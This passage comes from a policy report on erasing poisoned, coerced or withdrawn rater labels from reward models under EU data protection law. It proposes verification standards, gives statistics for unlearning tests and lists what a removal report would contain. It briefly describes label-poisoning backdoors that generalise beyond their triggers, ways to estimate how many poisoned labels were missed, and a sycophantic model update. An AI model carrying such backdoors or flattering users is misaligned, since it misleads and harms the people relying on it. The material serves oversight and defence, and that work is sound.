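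Deleting labels does nothing about low pay or psychological harm, and it may destroy evidence. Under Article 18 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people whose data a company has used unlawfully can oppose erasure and have the company store the data without otherwise using them. Raters in a dispute with their employer could use this right to keep their labels out of training but available to a court. It would therefore make sense for a regulator to ask the raters which remedy they want, perhaps through a union, since the employer learns who made an individual complaint.

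To identify coerced labels, the developer needs the contractor's records. If the contractor processes personal data on the developer's behalf, Article 28 of the GDPR requires their contract to allow audits and to let the developer choose whether the contractor deletes or returns the data when the work ends. A developer that chooses deletion may lose the only link between the raters and their labels.

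### Three possible standards

A regulator could require evidence that behaviour is back to normal, that the model is within a stated bound of a retrained one, or that the provider did not use the labels in training. The table matches each standard to the reason for removal. It is a proposal based on the experiments described so far, and no regulator has adopted it.

| Standard | Poisoned labels | Coerced labels | Withdrawn labels |
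|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour restored | Essential | Relevant if coercion changed the answers | Almost no evidence |
| Close to a retrained model | Useful if the forget set is complete | Good evidence | Good evidence if the bound covers everything the person contributed |
| Verified record that the labels were not used | Insufficient alone, because undetected poison may remain | Best evidence, together with collection records | Best evidence |

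Testing behaviour costs least and reveals nothing about the training data. It may be the only option for a small company that downloaded its reward model and never had the labels. If none of 300 randomly chosen prompts with a known trigger produces a harmful answer, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of harmful answers on such prompts is below 1 per cent. This result does not apply to other triggers. Since Dutta and colleagues' anger backdoor also worked on topics absent from the poisoned data, a regulator should insist on test prompts that differ from the attacker's examples.

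Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one detects both leftover influence and overcorrection. But a provider that can train the comparison model could simply use that model instead. Retraining a reward model of the size that Min and colleagues trained takes about half an hour on one chip. The standard is more useful for policies that take a lot of compute to retrain, or for approving an unlearning method once so that a provider could then apply it to many requests. Each approval would have to be limited to one kind of model, because Sarmasarkar and colleagues found that the same method can perform very differently on another kind.

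For flipped labels, the provider should also compare the model with one trained on the corrected labels, since even exact unlearning does not restore the raters' true choices.

The regulator also has to choose the bound. If a certificate covers the whole forget set at ε = 2.9, a tester who starts with even odds can become 95 per cent sure that the provider unlearned instead of retraining. Neither the GDPR nor the EDPB's opinion indicates how small ε would have to be.

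A verified training record suits labels that have no visible effect, and it does not depend on someone choosing the right test. Thudi and colleagues also argue that weights alone can't prove unlearning, which is another reason to favour a training record. Computing is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a small provider, since the saved weights from a run with 15,000 labels fit in about 20 gigabytes if training adjusts only an adapter. The provider also needs engineers to set up logging before training starts. To protect its data, it can give access to an auditor bound by confidentiality, or produce a cryptographic proof, which would take about 34 hours for the same run.

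So much effort may seem excessive for one label that shifts a prediction by two percentage points, and the EDPB's emphasis on proportionality supports that view. A lighter rule for single withdrawals would require the provider to leave the label out of all new training and set a date for retiring the models trained on it. Anthropic's policy already covers the first part for users' chats, but the deadline would be new. This rule would not be enough if a contractor had coerced a whole workforce or a poisoned model was still causing harm.

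### How much a passed test proves

Passing a test is good evidence of forgetting only if a model that retained some influence from the labels would probably have failed. Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that a provider removed the labels fully or left a weak trace that makes each guess about a planted label right 55 per cent of the time. The test with 100 planted labels detects this trace in only about a quarter of cases, so a pass lowers the probability that the trace remains from 50 per cent to 44 per cent. With 1,000 planted labels, the test detects the trace 93 per cent of the time, and a pass lowers the probability to 7 per cent.

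Providers should report how often each test would detect a stated amount of leftover influence and how often it raises a false alarm. They should also commit to a set of tests in advance. Suppose there are five independent tests, each with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a failed removal. If the removal has failed, a provider that runs all five and publishes only the best result has a 67 per cent chance of reporting a pass.

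If the provider has to pass all five tests, a failed removal gets through about three times in 10,000. But at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per test, an honest provider would fail at least one test 23 per cent of the time. Lowering the rate to 1 per cent per test reduces this to 5 per cent, but also makes each test less likely to detect a failed removal. Tests of the same model are rarely independent, so the true figures would be less extreme.

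The EDPB also says that withstanding well-known attacks shows only that a model resists those attacks. In its view, a company's unsupported claim of anonymity is not enough, and the declaration of conformity required by the AI Act is not conclusive evidence of compliance with data protection law. A sworn statement like Everalbum's makes lying riskier, but it can't help if the provider wrongly believes that its unlearning method works.

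### What a removal report would contain

The EDPB suggests that authorities check a company's records of which threats it considered, who tested the model, when and how they tested it, what the results were, and what the company told those deploying the model. A removal report could extend that list to unlearning. The contents below are also a proposal.

| Item | What the provider would state |
|---|---|
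| Forget set | How many labels it covers, why they had to go, how the provider found them, and how many it may have missed |
| Remedy | Whether the provider deleted, reversed or restricted the labels, and what the raters asked for |
| Starting network | Whether an earlier stage of training had used the same labels |
| Retrained control | How many controls the provider trained, from which starting network, or why it trained none |
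| Tests | Every test run, including failures, with false-alarm and detection rates |
| Other models | Each policy, distilled model and machine-labelled data set that depends on the old reward model, and what happened to it |
| Verifier | Who chose and paid the verifier, and what data, weights and logs it could examine |

For poisoned labels, the number missed is the hardest entry to fill in. Suppose a provider removes 300 poisoned labels from 100,000, then checks a random 1,000 of the rest and finds nothing wrong. It can say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the remaining labels are poisoned, which could still mean nearly 300. *SAFER* reports that an attack succeeded with that share of labels poisoned. To lower the limit to about 30 labels, the provider would have to check 10,000 and again find nothing wrong.

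Using two detection methods together can give a better estimate of how many bad labels exist. Suppose influence functions lead to 200 confirmed bad labels, tracing by account leads to 150, and 100 appear on both lists. Influence functions then caught two thirds of the labels that tracing found. If they caught the same share of all bad labels, this suggests a total of about 300, of which the provider has found 250, or 83 per cent. That is barely above the share at which retraining began to remove the backdoor in Goel and colleagues' image experiment. The estimate assumes that labels missed by one method are no more likely to be missed by the other. A careful attacker would try to evade both, and the true total would then be higher.

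The provider needs more than one retrained control, because retrained models also differ from each other. With 19 controls trained from different random seeds, the provider can check whether the unlearned model fits the removed labels better than all of them. If unlearning was exact, the model would do so by chance one time in 20. The controls for an 8-billion-parameter reward model would take half an hour each, or nine and a half hours in total on one chip. By the earlier estimate, retraining a policy of the same size takes about 17 hours, so 19 policy controls would take nearly two weeks.

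Companies that received the labels or the models also need to know about the removal. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a company that erases personal data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB says this duty may extend to telling a company that deploys a model trained on unlawfully processed data. Whether the duty covers a student model distilled from the policy is untested.

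Reports would be easier to compare if they described their tests in a standard form. Xue and colleagues rate verification methods on seven properties, including the access they need, whether they work for single records and whether they rely on data planted beforehand. A report could use these properties as headings. Its public version should give only totals, since a list of removed labels would reveal who had withdrawn.

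Proof also conflicts with erasure, because someone has to keep a removed label to test whether the model has forgotten it. The rater could hold the only copy. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their personal data, so a rater could request one before asking for erasure and later give it to the verifier. The copy would need to include both answers, which may not count as the rater's personal data, just as exam questions did not count as Nowak's. The provider would also have to keep the old model until the check is finished, then delete it.

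Anthropic's privacy pages explain which data it will leave out of future training, but they do not report removing data from existing models. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update comes closer to the proposed format. It identifies a reward signal that contributed to the problem, explains why testing missed the problem and gives the dates of the rollback, but does not describe removing any label's influence from a reward model.

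Standards bodies have not filled the gap. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament, they had published one harmonised standard under the AI Act, on quality management, and were still developing the others for high-risk systems. The European Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It refers providers of these models to a code of practice, but following the code does not create a legal presumption that they comply with the Act.
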